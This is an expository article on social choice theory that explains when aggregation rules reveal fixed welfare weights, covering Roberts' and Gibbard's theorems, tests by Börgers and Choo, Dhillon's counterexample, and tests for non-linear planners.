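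*Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out that the theorem doesn't apply when, as is common in auctions, receiving nothing is worth zero to a bidder and extra items never reduce the value of a bundle. Suppose an auctioneer selling one painting to three bidders cubes the second bidder's bid, leaves the other two bids unchanged, and sells to the bidder with the highest resulting number. If the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, everyone has a reason to bid truthfully, but the rule doesn't give the bidders fixed weights. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate for two natural problems* (2017) notes that in auctions of several units, some truthful rules outside the VCG family perform better than any rule within it.

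The theorem no longer holds if the size of valuations is limited. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) gives an example with two people, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. Applied to the council's projects, the rule adds the two people's values with equal weights, subtracts 1.5 from the pool's total, and chooses the project with the highest total. But if person 1 prefers the library to the park by at least 0.5 and person 2 prefers the park to the library by at least 0.5, the library wins.

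Suppose both people value the pool at almost nothing. When person 1's stake in the library is 0.2, the winner changes when person 2's stake is 0.2, and when person 1's stake is 0.4, the winner changes when person 2's is 0.4. But when person 1's stake is 0.6, the library wins whatever person 2 reports. An observer who tested only small stakes would conclude that the two people have equal weights, and would miss person 1's power to impose the library.

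The assumption about money matters too. Ma and colleagues show that a version of the theorem still holds if the extra amount a person would pay for the library instead of the park doesn't depend on the price of the park. But it can fail after even a small departure from this condition. Suppose that paying a dollar lowers each person's utility by either 1 or 1.01 units, depending on which project the council builds, and that every combination of these losses and the projects' values is possible. A truthful rule that doesn't use chance and can select any of three or more projects must then be a fixed-price dictatorship, in which one person chooses a project from a list of fixed prices. If an observer finds weights of 2, 1 and 1 in such a setting, the rule cannot be truthful.

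### Random dictatorship

Many rules, such as those for elections, don't involve payments. If people may rank the outcomes in any order, a truthful voting rule that doesn't use chance and can select any of three or more outcomes must be a dictatorship. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out which truthful rules are possible when the rule can use chance.

*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) states Gibbard's theorem for rules in which people report strict rankings of at least three outcomes. If a rule is unanimous (an outcome that everyone ranks first is certain to win) and strategy-proof (nobody can misreport to raise their chance of getting one of their top k outcomes, for any k), then it is a random dictatorship. It draws one person with fixed probabilities and selects that person's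 favourite. Without unanimity, the theorem also allows mixtures that include rules that can select only two outcomes, and rules other than dictatorship in which only one person's ranking matters, as *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) explains.

In a random dictatorship, a coalition's weight is the chance that its favourite outcome wins when all its members rank that outcome first and nobody else does. Suppose the rule picks person 1 with probability 50% and persons 2 and 3 with probability 25% each. The table compares a profile in which all three people have different favourites with one in which persons 2 and 3 share a favourite.

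| Favourites of persons 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of library | Chance of park | Chance of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, park, pool | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Library, park, park | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The comparison shows why these weights add up. In the first row, person 3 ranks the pool first, the park second and the library last. In the second row, person 3 swaps the pool and the park. This swap cannot change the library's chance. If it lowered that chance, someone with the first ranking would report the second to avoid the library, and if it raised the chance, someone with the second ranking would report the first. After the swap, nobody ranks the pool first, so its chance is zero and its 25% must go to the park. The weight of {2, 3} is therefore 25% + 25%. For larger groups, the members can switch one at a time. Coalition weights also add under the Extended Pareto rule, but there they measure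 the social value of people's utility.

Here a person's weight is their chance of being drawn, not a welfare weight. If person 2's stake in the park rises from $1,000 to $1 million, the park still has a 25% chance of being chosen, so the threshold method detects no switch. A random dictatorship can also violate the Pareto condition. Suppose the example with four alternatives also includes a compromise that gives each person a 0–1 utility of 0.9 but is nobody's first choice, so it is never chosen. The draw gives the three people expected utilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so all of them would prefer the compromise, and no positive welfare weights can represent a rule that selects the draw instead.

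An observer who doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate them from repeated draws. Estimating a probability of 50% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 400 draws.

Ties in people's preferences complicate the measurement. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) describes random serial dictatorship as perhaps the best-known extension of Gibbard's rule to people who are indifferent between some outcomes. The rule puts people in a random order, and each in turn narrows the choice to their favourites among the outcomes that remain. Suppose there are three people and all orders are equally likely. Person 1 likes the park and the pool equally, person 2 wants the park, and person 3 wants the pool. The park wins half the time, although person 2 comes first only a third of the time. The observer should therefore measure weights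 in profiles without ties.

### Rules that choose a shortlist

In their own results, from July 2026, Karmokar and colleagues study rules that select a set of outcomes, possibly using chance, from which a later procedure picks the winner. The set could be a shortlist of job candidates, for example. If people can have their own beliefs about which outcome on a shortlist will win, the only unanimous and strategy-proof rules are still random dictatorships, and every shortlist they select contains only one outcome.

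More rules are possible if everyone treats the outcomes on a shortlist as equally likely to win. A random bi-dictatorship draws one or two people with fixed probabilities and shortlists their favourites. One of Karmokar and colleagues' examples uses the following probabilities.

| Drawn | 1 alone | 2 alone | 3 alone | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

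A coalition's weight is now the chance that its favourite is the only outcome on the shortlist. Persons 1 and 2 have weights of 0.2 and 0.1, but together they have a weight of 0.5, because their shared favourite is also the only outcome on the shortlist when the rule draws both of them. Person 1 has the highest individual weight, but person 2's favourite is the most likely to be on the shortlist, with a chance of 0.7 compared with 0.4 for person 1's and 0.5 for person 3's. The observer therefore has to state which of these two chances the weights measure.

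Comparing a three-way split with a merger gives the general formula. Suppose group S wants the library, T wants the park and everyone else wants the pool. If the members of T switch to the library, the total chance of the three shortlists made up of the library, the park or both stays the same, because otherwise someone could gain by misreporting. After the switch, only the library alone remains possible among these three. Writing v for a coalition's weight,

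v(S ∪ T) = v(S) + v(T) + the chance of a shortlist with both the library and the park.

The weights add up only if the rule never shortlists the two outcomes together.

With at most three people, random bi-dictatorships are the only unanimous and strategy-proof rules. With four or more people and exactly three outcomes, Karmokar and colleagues find a larger class, which they call coalition-weighted rules. The weights must meet four conditions:

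- The empty group has a weight of 0, and the whole society has a weight of 1.
- Adding members never lowers a group's weight.
- For any two groups, the weight of their union plus the weight of their overlap is at least the sum of their own weights.
- The chances of all the shortlists add up to 1, however people divide into three groups.

In an example with four people, a group's weight depends only on its size: 0.09 for one person, 0.27 for two, 0.59 for three and 1 for all four. No random bi-dictatorship has these weights. If two people want the library, one wants the park and one wants the pool, the shortlist contains only the library with probability 0.27. It contains just the library and the park with probability 0.59 − 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.23.

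With four or more outcomes, the rule must again be a random bi-dictatorship, because a coalition's weight must equal the sum of its members' individual weights plus a fixed amount for each pair of members. The weights in the example don't meet this condition. If four people want four different outcomes, each outcome is alone on the shortlist with probability 0.09, and each of the six pairs appears with probability 0.27 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.09. These probabilities add up to 0.9, not 1. If each person's weight stays at 0.09, each pair must add about 0.107, so the weight of two people must be about 0.287 instead of 0.27.

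If a fair draw from the shortlist decides the winner, a group's final chance of getting its favourite is additive over disjoint groups, even under the coalition-weighted rules. In the example with three outcomes, the library's final chance is 0.27 + 0.23/2 + 0.23/2 = 0.5, and the park and the pool have 0.25 each, so each of the four people contributes 0.25. In general, the final chance of a group S is (1 + v(S) − v(everyone else))/2, and the fourth condition ensures that these chances are additive.

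## Checking whether weights change when preferences change

Under Roberts's theorem, a truthful rule that meets the conditions keeps the same weights whatever people report. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to one profile at a time. Suppose an observer finds weights of 2, 1 and 1. The higher weight may belong to person 1, whatever person 1 wants, or it may belong to person 1's tastes and pass to anyone who comes to share them. The observer cannot tell these cases apart from a single profile, because the planner's judgements about it are the same in both.

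Börgers and Choo describe two planners who are consistent with Harsanyi's premises. One considers it bad taste to rank a certain alternative above another, and almost ignores people who do. The other gives extra weight to people whose preferences are very unlike everyone else's, perhaps to protect minorities.

Suppose a town council can fund one of many projects, including a casino and a library. A paternalistic planner gives a weight of 0.5 to anyone who prefers the casino to the library, and 1 to everyone else. A protective planner gives a weight of 2 to anyone whose ranking of the two nobody else shares, and 1 to everyone else. Both planners apply these weights to utilities scaled from 0 to 1.

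| Profile | Prefer the casino | Prefer the library | Paternalistic planner's weights | Protective planner's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Second | Persons 1 and 3 | Person 2 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 1, 2, 1 |

An observer who saw only the first profile might conclude that one planner is biased against person 1 and the other in person 1's favour. Börgers and Choo propose three conditions on how the revealed rate between two people may change from one profile to another, and the observer can use each as a test.

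### Separability

Under separability, the ratio of two people's weights depends only on those two people's preferences. The observer compares profiles in which persons i and j keep their preferences while other people's change, and checks that wᵢ/wⱼ stays the same.

Only person 3's preferences change between the two profiles in the table. The protective planner's ratio w₁/w₂ falls from 2 to 0.5, so this planner fails. The paternalistic planner's ratio stays at 0.5. This planner passes in every other case too, because each person's weight depends only on that person's own ranking of the casino and the library.

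Börgers and Choo prove that if a planner satisfies the Pareto condition and separability, each person's weight is a function of that person's preferences alone. For three people, the proof starts from the fact that the ratios around a loop multiply to 1:

(w₁/w₂) × (w₂/w₃) × (w₃/w₁) = 1.

1. Change only person 2's preferences. By separability, w₃/w₁ stays the same. If the change multiplies w₁/w₂ by k, it must therefore divide w₂/w₃ by k.
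2. The ratio w₁/w₂ does not depend on person 3's preferences, so neither does k. The ratio w₂/w₃ does not depend on person 1's preferences, so again neither does k. That leaves only person 2's old and new preferences.
3. Now start from a reference profile and change people's preferences one person at a time. Each change rescales one person's weight relative to everyone else's, by a factor that depends only on that person's preferences.

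Börgers and Choo use the same idea, but they take logarithms of the weights and arrange any number of people in a circle. The proof needs at least three people. With only two, there is no third person whose preferences could change, so every planner passes the check.

The condition is older than Harsanyi's theorem. The economist Marcus Fleming used a similar one in 1952 to derive utilitarianism without lotteries, and his result covered many profiles. Harsanyi avoided the condition by assuming that planners satisfy the vNM axioms, but his theorem covers only one profile. He still defended the condition, arguing that it excludes the interests of a "superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values".

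### Invariance

The second test checks whether a person's weight changes with that person's own preferences. Börgers and Choo require the weight to stay constant only when the change concerns a redundant alternative, one that everybody finds exactly as good as some lottery over the others. Requiring a constant weight for every change in preferences would assume the conclusion.

Suppose person i ranks alternative b between a and c, and everyone else is indifferent among the three. If only i's utility for b changes, and it stays between i's utilities for a and c, then under invariance the ratio of i's weight to anyone else's must stay the same.

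Suppose a and c are person 1's best and worst projects, and b is the casino. Person 1's utility for the casino rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the library stays at 0.5. Everyone finds the casino as good as a 20% chance of a with c otherwise before the change, and as good as an 80% chance afterwards. Person 1 now prefers the casino to the library, so the paternalistic planner cuts person 1's weight from 1 to 0.5 and fails the test.

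Dhillon and Mertens used a similar condition in their derivation of relative utilitarianism. According to Börgers and Choo, they defended it by pointing out that such a change doesn't affect which combinations of expected utilities are attainable. A planner who cares only about those combinations has no reason to change the weights.

The condition has large consequences when separability holds, even though it looks narrow. A person's weight then doesn't depend on anyone else's preferences, so the observer may choose a profile in which the others are indifferent among the three alternatives. What the observer learns about person i's weight in that profile applies in every other profile. As Börgers and Choo point out, a series of such changes can turn any preference into any other. The columns of the table give a person's utilities for four projects. In three steps, the person goes from liking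 the casino best to liking it least.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Library | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Park | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each step changes one project's utility while some other project stays at 1 and another stays at 0. So the person must come to like the library as much as the casino before the casino can stop being the favourite. By invariance, no step changes the person's weight, so it is the same at the start and the end. A planner who passes both tests therefore gives each person a constant weight.

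A planner can fail the invariance test without disapproving of anyone's tastes, because the planner's weights may be constant on a different scale. Suppose the planner adds up the dollar values of outcomes to people, and each extra dollar adds the same amount to person 1's utility. Alternative c, person 1's worst, changes nothing, and b gives person 1 $1,000. If b has a utility of 0.1, the gap between person 1's worst and best alternatives is worth $10,000. If person 1 comes to care less about money and b's utility falls to 0.05, the same gap is worth $20,000. The planner's weight on person 1's 0–1 utility then doubles, although a dollar to person 1 counts as much as before.

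Invariance is much weaker than Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the social ranking of two alternatives may depend only on how people rank those two. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem, which assumes this condition, still holds when everyone has vNM preferences. Peitler and Schlag use an example by Pearce to argue that Arrow's condition is too strong. Four of five children prefer x to y, because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y gives each 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. How the children rank other alternatives can reveal how much is at stake for each of them, but under Arrow's condition the planner cannot use this information.

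### Anonymity

A planner with constant weights of 2, 1 and 1 passes both tests, so the observer needs a third test to find out whether constant weights are equal. The observer swaps two people's preferences and checks whether their weights swap too. If person 1 wants the casino and person 2 wants the library, this planner gives the casino's supporter twice the weight of the library's supporter before the swap and half the weight after it, so the planner fails. A planner who passes all three tests must have equal weights on 0–1 utility and is therefore a relative utilitarian.

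Swapping people's names reveals little on its own. The paternalistic and protective planners both pass this test because neither considers who holds a preference.

Börgers and Choo use an approximate version of the test, because two people never have exactly the same possible preferences in the profiles they study. If a series of profiles approaches an exact swap, the ratios must approach the original ones with the names exchanged. This version also rules out sudden jumps in the weights. The paternalistic planner would fail, because a tiny change in the tastes of someone who is indifferent between the casino and the library can halve that person's weight. A planner whose discount grew gradually with the strength of the preference would pass.

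A single changed ratio shows that a planner violates separability or invariance, but no finite number of unchanged ratios can prove that the planner satisfies them, because both conditions concern every profile in the domain. The observer must also assume that the planner's own outlook stays the same while people's preferences change.

### How many people and alternatives the tests need

Börgers and Choo's theorem requires a set of profiles that is rich enough for the tests but avoids cases in which the planner reveals no rate:

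- There are at least three people, and any combination of their possible preferences can occur.
- Every profile satisfies independent prospects, so there must be more alternatives than people.
- Small steps like those in the table connect all of a person's possible preferences. For any three alternatives, each person also has a possible preference that is indifferent among them.
- Each person's possible preferences come arbitrarily close to every vNM preference, apart from complete indifference.

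Börgers and Choo show that such a set exists when there are more than six times as many alternatives as people (at least 19 alternatives for three people and 61 for ten) by constructing one. They let each person give a utility of 1 to at most three alternatives and 0 to at most two. With n people, at most 5n alternatives then have a utility of 0 or 1 for someone. At least n + 1 alternatives remain, and Börgers and Choo take everyone's utilities for these from special irrational numbers, so that no person's utility function can be a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. The independent prospects condition therefore holds.

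The factor of six comes from this construction and has no ethical meaning. Börgers and Choo do not consider the requirement unreasonable, since there are probably far more possible income tax codes than US citizens. It is harder to meet when a council is choosing among three sites for a library. The observer can still run the tests there on any profiles that reveal a rate, but the theorem does not guarantee that passing them implies constant weights.

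### Dhillon's theorem and its counterexample

The three tests are close to the axioms that Dhillon used in 1998 to derive relative utilitarianism. The main difference is that Dhillon started from the Extended Pareto rule rather than separability. The rule implies separability because a planner who follows it ranks lotteries for the pair {i, j} without considering anyone else's preferences, and the ratio of the pair's weights stays the same in the ranking for the whole society.

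The working paper *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) restated the rule as a comparison of three profiles. In the first, group 1 has its actual preferences and everyone in group 2 is indifferent to everything. In the second, the groups swap roles. If the planner prefers p to q in both, the planner must also prefer p to q in the third profile, where both groups have their actual preferences. An observer can check this version without asking the planner to rank anything on behalf of a smaller group.

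Part A of Dhillon's first theorem concerns societies with at least four people and four alternatives. In these societies, a rule satisfies the Extended Pareto axiom if and only if it divides each person's utility by a number that depends only on that person's preferences, then adds up the results. This formula applies to profiles with at least three linearly independent utility functions. If the rule also satisfies anonymity, the number is calculated the same way for everyone. A further condition about redundant alternatives makes the number equal to the range of the person's utility, and dividing by the range gives 0–1 utility.

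Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, show that part A is false. They read part A as requiring the rule to cover only profiles with at least three independent utility functions. The published statement leaves out this condition, but Dhillon confirmed this reading to them.

This restriction removes profiles that the published proof relies on. Dhillon finds how the planner ranks lotteries for a pair by making everyone outside the pair indifferent, which leaves at most two independent utility functions. The proof that the axiom implies the ordinary Pareto condition depends on the same step.

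This example, which is not from Börgers and Choo's note, shows what can go wrong. A planner adds up four people's 0–1 utilities, then adds a bonus of 1 to every project that preserves the town's old church. When the planner ranks projects for a smaller group, the total includes the whole bonus for any three people, half of it for any two, and none of it for one person. However we divide the four people into two groups, the groups' totals add up to society's total, so if both groups prefer p to q, society does too.

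The published axiom applies only to divisions of the whole society into two groups, so the planner satisfies it. But if each person prefers a project that demolishes the church by 0.1, the planner still preserves the church, by 1 to 0.4. This violates the Pareto condition, so no positive weights can represent the planner's rule. The planner would fail if the allowed profiles included ones in which two people are indifferent to everything, because Dhillon requires a group to be indifferent when all its members are. Applying the Extended Pareto rule within every coalition would also exclude this planner, because half of the bonus could then not outweigh the preferences of two people who both want to demolish the church.

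Börgers and Choo do not know whether Dhillon's main result can be repaired, and Karni and Weymark call its correctness an open question. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi reach a conclusion about weights similar to Dhillon's in a different setting. Their theorem about coalitions also applies if we treat the members as preferences rather than people. Each preference then has a weight that does not depend on which others are present. But all the preferences must agree about at least one pair of lotteries, so the theorem doesn't cover two people with exactly opposite preferences.

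### Continuity in place of separability

Dhillon and Mertens replaced the Extended Pareto rule with a weak condition that social preferences respond positively to individual ones, and added a continuity condition. Their proof needs continuity. According to Börgers and Choo, the other axioms alone allow a person's weight to depend on how many people share that person's preferences. A planner who weighted people this way would fail the separability test.

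The continuity condition is complicated because relative utilitarianism is not continuous in the ordinary sense. Suppose Ann's utilities for North, Centre and South are 1, 0.52 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.49 and 1. The totals are 1, 1.01 and 1, so a relative utilitarian prefers Centre. If Ann's and Bob's utilities for Centre move towards 0.5, the relative utilitarian keeps preferring Centre until both reach 0.5, and then becomes indifferent among all lotteries over the three sites. Graciela Chichilnisky proved that every anonymous rule that respects unanimity has at least one such jump. Dhillon saw no clear ethical meaning in the continuity condition, which was a reason to look for a proof without it.

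*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends Dhillon and Mertens's result to people who disagree about probabilities. The planner averages their beliefs and adds up their 0–1 utilities.

Peitler and Schlag's derivation covers all vNM profiles, including those in which people have identical or opposite preferences, and needs only 2n + 4 alternatives for n people. That is 10 for three people, compared with 19 in Börgers and Choo's construction. Besides the vNM axioms, the Pareto condition and anonymity, one version requires two things of the planner:

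- Removing alternatives from the menu of feasible options does not change how the planner ranks the rest.
- The ranking of the menu does not depend on people's preferences about "comparable" alternatives outside it. An alternative is comparable if each person finds it as good as some lottery over the others, and these lotteries may differ from person to person.

The second requirement is more demanding than invariance. In the three-person example, a compromise worth 0.9 to everyone is comparable, because each person finds it as good as a 90% chance of their own favourite and a 10% chance of a₀. The compromise is not redundant, because no single lottery over a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ gives all three people 0.9. If such a compromise is not on the menu, Peitler and Schlag's planner must ignore changes in people's views of it. Börgers and Choo's invariance condition does not cover these changes. The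 stronger requirement helps Peitler and Schlag do without separability.

### Starting from utilities instead of preferences

Mongin had already proved in 1994 that weights are constant across profiles, but his planner starts from numerical utility functions rather than preferences. The planner must satisfy the vNM axioms and a weak Pareto condition about shared indifference, and must rank any two lotteries using only the utility numbers people attach to them. Then, if there are at least three alternatives that are not lotteries over one another, a single list of weights fits every profile and is unique up to scale.

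The proof first shows that the planner's ranking depends only on people's utilities. If lotteries x and y give people the same utilities in one profile as x′ and y′ do in another, the planner must rank both pairs in the same way. The planner therefore has a single ranking of lists of utilities, which applies in all profiles. Since this ranking satisfies the vNM axioms, it must be given by a weighted sum. The paternalistic planner would fail at the first step, because person 1's view of the casino can affect how this planner ranks two other projects whose utilities have not changed.

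Mongin's theorem is useful only to an observer who knows what the utility numbers mean. If Ann's utilities all double while her preferences stay the same, her weight doesn't change but her influence doubles. An observer who knows only preferences might want to require that rescaling one person's utilities makes no difference. Mongin shows that this requirement, together with the full Pareto condition and his requirement about the two lotteries' utilities, makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences the planner follows whatever the others want. Börgers and Choo avoid this result because 0–1 utilities use information about each person's best and worst alternatives, not just the two lotteries.

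### Equal weights within one profile

Mongin also argued that a theorem about a single profile cannot justify equal weights. Harsanyi had at one point assumed that the social sum treats people's utilities symmetrically. But the form of the sum may vary from profile to profile, so symmetry in one profile could be a coincidence. Mongin concluded that justifying equal weights requires a condition that compares profiles, such as anonymity.

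Karni and Weymark show that this claim is too strong. They add an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's premises. If a choice affects only two people, and one person's gain in 0–1 utility equals the other's loss, the planner must be indifferent. This makes the two people's weights equal. Given independent prospects, such a choice exists for every pair, so everyone has the same weight. If the planner satisfies the condition in every profile, the weights are also constant across profiles, and no condition linking one profile to another is needed.

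Karni and Weymark's condition assumes more than anonymity does. They accept as a normative judgement that equal changes in 0–1 utility deserve equal treatment, whereas Börgers and Choo derive equal treatment from how the planner's trade-offs respond to changes in preferences.

The impartiality condition is a much easier test to apply, because n − 1 well-chosen questions can show whether n people have equal weights in a given profile. But the answer holds only for that profile. If all three residents prefer the library to the casino, nobody is alone in their ranking, and the protective planner gives everyone a weight of 1. The planner then passes Karni and Weymark's test, but would fail it if one resident came to prefer the casino.

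## Testing whether the rule has fixed weights at all

Separability, invariance and anonymity concern how weights change from one profile to another. An observer who uses them assumes that the planner adds up weighted utilities within each profile. A planner might instead multiply utilities or help whoever is worst off. If the observer sees only a few of that planner's choices, he or she can still calculate weights that fit those choices.

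### One choice fits several rules

Suppose a planner divides a budget between two people, and the best attainable combinations of utility satisfy u₁² + u₂² = 1. The planner chooses (0.6, 0.8). Someone maximizing 3u₁ + 4u₂ would also choose this point, since it scores 5, compared with 4.8 for (0.8, 0.6) and about 4.95 for equal utilities.

Someone who chooses (0.6, 0.8) could be maximizing either the weighted sum 3u₁ + 4u₂ or the weighted product u₁⁹ × u₂¹⁶. Near that point, raising person 1's utility by 0.004 lowers person 2's by about 0.003. The weighted sum stays about the same, because 3 × 0.004 equals 4 × 0.003. In a weighted product, the exponents apply to percentage changes. Person 1 gains 0.667% and person 2 loses 0.375%. The product also stays about the same, because 9 × 0.667 and 16 × 0.375 are both about 6.

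To convert the weights into exponents, the observer multiplies each weight by the person's utility. With weights of 3 and 4 and utilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the exponents are in the ratio 3 × 0.6 to 4 × 0.8, or 9:16. The conversion works whenever the weights and utilities are positive, so a choice that fits a weighted sum also fits a weighted product. Exponents have the advantage that they don't depend on the unit of utility. If the observer uses a scale that doubles person 1's utility numbers, the weights change from 3:4 to 1.5:4, but the exponents are still 9:16. The exponents do depend on where each person's zero is, because percentage changes in utility do.

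We can distinguish the rules by observing the planner's choice from another menu. Suppose the planner can divide one unit of utility between the two people in any way. With fixed weights of 3 and 4, the planner would choose (0, 1), because person 2's utility always counts for more. With the weighted product, the planner would choose (0.36, 0.64). A planner who maximizes the lower of u₁/0.6 and u₂/0.8 would also have chosen (0.6, 0.8) from the first menu, but would choose about (0.43, 0.57) from the second.

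### Why some weights always fit

An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if nobody can gain without someone else losing. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard result that every efficient point maximizes some weighted sum of utilities with nonnegative weights, if the set of attainable utilities is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The set of attainable expected utilities is convex if the planner can use any lottery over the outcomes.

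For two people, no attainable point is better for both than an efficient point. The points that are better for both form a convex set, so a straight line through the efficient point separates them from the attainable set. The coefficients in the line's equation are the weights. They cannot be negative, because the better points extend without limit towards higher utility for each person, and a negative weight would put some of them on the wrong side of the line.

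Without convexity, a single choice can rule out a weighted sum. Suppose the only options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the planner can't use lotteries. The third option is efficient, but maximizing a weighted sum never selects it, because it scores 0.4 times the total weight and the better of the other two scores at least 0.5 times the total. A planner who maximizes the product of utilities does choose it. If lotteries are allowed, a coin flip between the first two options gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so the third is no longer efficient.

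When all lotteries are available, an observer can always find weights that explain a single efficient choice, so finding such weights is no evidence that the planner maximizes a weighted sum of utilities.

### Repeating the trade-off at different utility levels

A weighted utilitarian trades one person's utility for another's at the same rate everywhere, so the observer can test for fixed weights by measuring that rate at several points, using small changes in utility. Suppose the planner maximizes the sum of the square roots of two people's utilities. At (0.25, 0.25), a small gain to one person offsets an equal loss to the other, which gives weights of 1:1. At (0.64, 0.16), the planner is almost indifferent about taking 0.02 from person 1 to give 0.01 to person 2, because the sum of the square roots stays at about 1.2. The weights there are 1:2, so the planner's rule does not have fixed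 weights.

The table compares this planner with four others. The Nash product multiplies the two utilities, and maximin ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person.

| What the planner maximizes | Weights at (0.25, 0.25) | Weights at (0.64, 0.16) | Weights at (0.81, 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ + u₂ | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| √u₁ + √u₂ | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:3 |
| Nash product, u₁ × u₂ | 1:1 | 1:4 | 1:9 |
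| The lower of 2u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 2u₂ | no single ratio | 1:2 | 1:2 |
| Maximin, the lower of u₁ and u₂ | no single ratio | 0:1 | 0:1 |

A Nash planner's weights are inversely proportional to people's utilities. A maximin planner gives the better-off person no weight, and the weights switch when the other person becomes better off. At equal utilities, no gain to one person makes up for a loss to the other, so the observer can't find a ratio of weights. The planner in the fourth row counts a loss to either person at equal utilities twice as much as a gain to the other.

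One test at unequal utilities is not enough to identify the rule. The square-root planner and the planner in the fourth row both have weights of 1:2 at (0.64, 0.16), but at (0.81, 0.09) the square-root planner's weights change to 1:3 and the other planner's stay at 1:2. The second test must change the ratio of the two people's utilities. Halving both utilities, from (0.64, 0.16) to (0.32, 0.08), leaves every weight ratio in the table unchanged, so an observer who compared only these points would conclude that all five planners have fixed weights.

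The first three rules belong to a family in which

w₂/w₁ = k × (u₁/u₂)ʳ,

where k is constant. For a weighted sum r is 0, for weighted square roots it is ½, and for a weighted product it is 1. For the square-root planner, the ratio w₂/w₁ doubles when u₁/u₂ rises from 1 to 4, so r is ½. The choice of (0.6, 0.8) from the circular frontier gives only one equation for two unknowns, and for that reason it fits both a sum and a product.

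A changing rate can also mean that the observer has chosen the wrong scale. The square-root planner has constant weights of 1:1 on the square roots, just as the planner in Weymark's argument had constant weights until the observer squared the utilities. If the observer is using expected vNM utilities, the scale can't be the explanation, and the planner must be violating one of Harsanyi's premises. A square-root planner, for example, values (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 1 each but a coin flip between them at about 1.41, which violates the independence axiom.

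### A test that needs only strict preferences

The observer can detect a non-linear rule without finding any indifferences. According to a theorem by the economists d'Aspremont and Gevers, which Che and colleagues report, a complete and transitive ranking of lists of utilities comes from a weighted sum with positive weights if and only if it satisfies the Pareto condition, continuity and invariance. Continuity means that small changes in people's utilities don't reverse a strict preference. Invariance, which differs from Börgers and Choo's condition of the same name, means that the ranking of two options doesn't change if we add the same amount to a person's utility in both, even if the amount differs between people, or multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number.

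Suppose option A gives two people utilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and option B gives them 0.3 each. The last four planners in the table all prefer B. If person 2's utility rises by 0.5 in both options, A becomes (0.6, 0.6) and B becomes (0.3, 0.8). All four planners then prefer A, so none of them can have fixed weights. A planner who weights both people's utilities equally prefers A both times.

The observer should raise only one person's utility. If both people's utilities rise by 0.5 in both options, the planner in the fourth row of the table still prefers B and passes the test, and so does the maximin planner. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, finds that the Pareto principle, continuity and cardinal full comparability (a requirement about comparing well-being) lead to weighted utilitarianism with variable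 weights. A planner following this rule can switch between lists of weights depending on who is worse off.

### Zero and negative weights

If the planner violates the Pareto condition, the observer may find a weight that is zero or negative. Suppose persons 2 and 3 both prefer p to q, person 1 is indifferent, and the planner is indifferent too. The revealed rate between persons 2 and 3 is then negative, because person 3 gains from p instead of losing. Either one of them has a negative weight or both have a weight of zero. The observer can find out which by testing an option that benefits only one of them. A zero weight is worth testing again at other utility levels, because a maximin planner who ignores person 1 at (0.64, 0.16) would give person 1 all the weight at (0.16, 0.64).

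A small negative weight makes little difference to the planner's judgements. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* measures a Pareto violation by how much more the planner values an option that nobody prefers to the alternative. Under mild conditions, the distance from the planner's utility function to the nearest weighted sum with nonnegative weights is exactly half of the largest violation. Suppose a planner values options at u₁ − 0.1u₂, and every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 is attainable. The largest violation is 0.1, the drop in the planner's valuation when person 2's utility rises from 0 to 1 and person 1's stays the same. The rule u₁ − 0.05 is always within 0.05 of the planner's valuation, so the observer can report weights of 1 and 0 with an error of at most 0.05 in the valuations.

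Some violations don't produce an odd weight. The planner who added a bonus of 1 to projects that preserve the old church would prefer a project that preserves it to one that doesn't, even if everyone were indifferent between the two. No weights, positive or negative, fit this planner exactly. If the planner's utility is otherwise the sum of people's utilities, that sum plus 0.5 is within 0.5 of the planner's valuation of every project.

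### Weights applied in sequence

The supporting-line argument guarantees nonnegative weights, but not positive ones. For example, if the circular frontier moves up by one unit, the best attainable combinations satisfy u₁² + (u₂ − 1)² = 1 with u₂ between 1 and 2. Lower utilities for person 2 are also attainable.

The point (1, 1) is efficient, because person 2 can gain only if person 1 loses. But a planner with positive weights never chooses it. With weights of 10:1 the planner chooses about (0.995, 1.1), and with weights of 100:1 about (0.99995, 1.01). However large the ratio, a small enough gain to person 2 takes so little from person 1 that the weighted sum rises. Weights of 1:0 allow (1, 1), but they also allow (1, 0.3), which is worse for person 2 and no better for person 1.

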